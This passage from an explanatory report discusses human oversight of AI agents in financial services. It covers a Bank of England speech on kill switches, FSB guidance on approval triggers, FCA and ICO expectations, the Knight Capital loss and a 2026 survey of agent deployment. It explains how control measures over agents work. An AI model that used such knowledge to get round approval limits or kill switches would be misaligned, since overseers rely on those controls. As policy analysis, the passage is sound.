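Breeden said in a speech in June that relying on a person to approve everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested considering kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. Seers (2026) described the speech as a possible change of course, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

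The Financial Stability Board's own draft guidance, also from June, was more favourable to human approval. It listed approval of every decision as one of six forms of oversight, suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. Its example was a health insurance claim, though ProPublica's reporting on Cigna weakens that example. For agents that handle money, the draft suggested that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. It also advised firms to investigate staff who approve everything, and it kept people and institutions accountable even where machines do the monitoring.

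The final version in October moved further towards human approval. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it calls for more intensive oversight of riskier uses and for clear triggers that make an agent seek approval. It also dropped a line about treating agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final version's warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. This is another reason for approval of an agent's limits to expire, since an agent that could only read accounts in March may be able to make payments by June.

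The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects firms to have human oversight, escalation triggers and senior managers who are personally accountable, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The same month, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warned that companies stay responsible for personal data when their AI acts autonomously (Hodge, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, 2026).

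Those who put accountability first are right that nobody can approve 1,500 trades a second. But accountability can't stop a trade either; it works only by giving somebody a reason to set good limits and test them beforehand. Knight's chief executive had already signed a certificate when his firm lost $460 million, so a senior manager should have to answer for specific things, such as whether the limits block an order and when someone last tried the kill switch. There is no good reason to stop asking a person first when an action is slow, rare and hard to undo.

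Most firms have not yet had to choose between human approval and speed. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms in 2026, and 105 answered in full. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.
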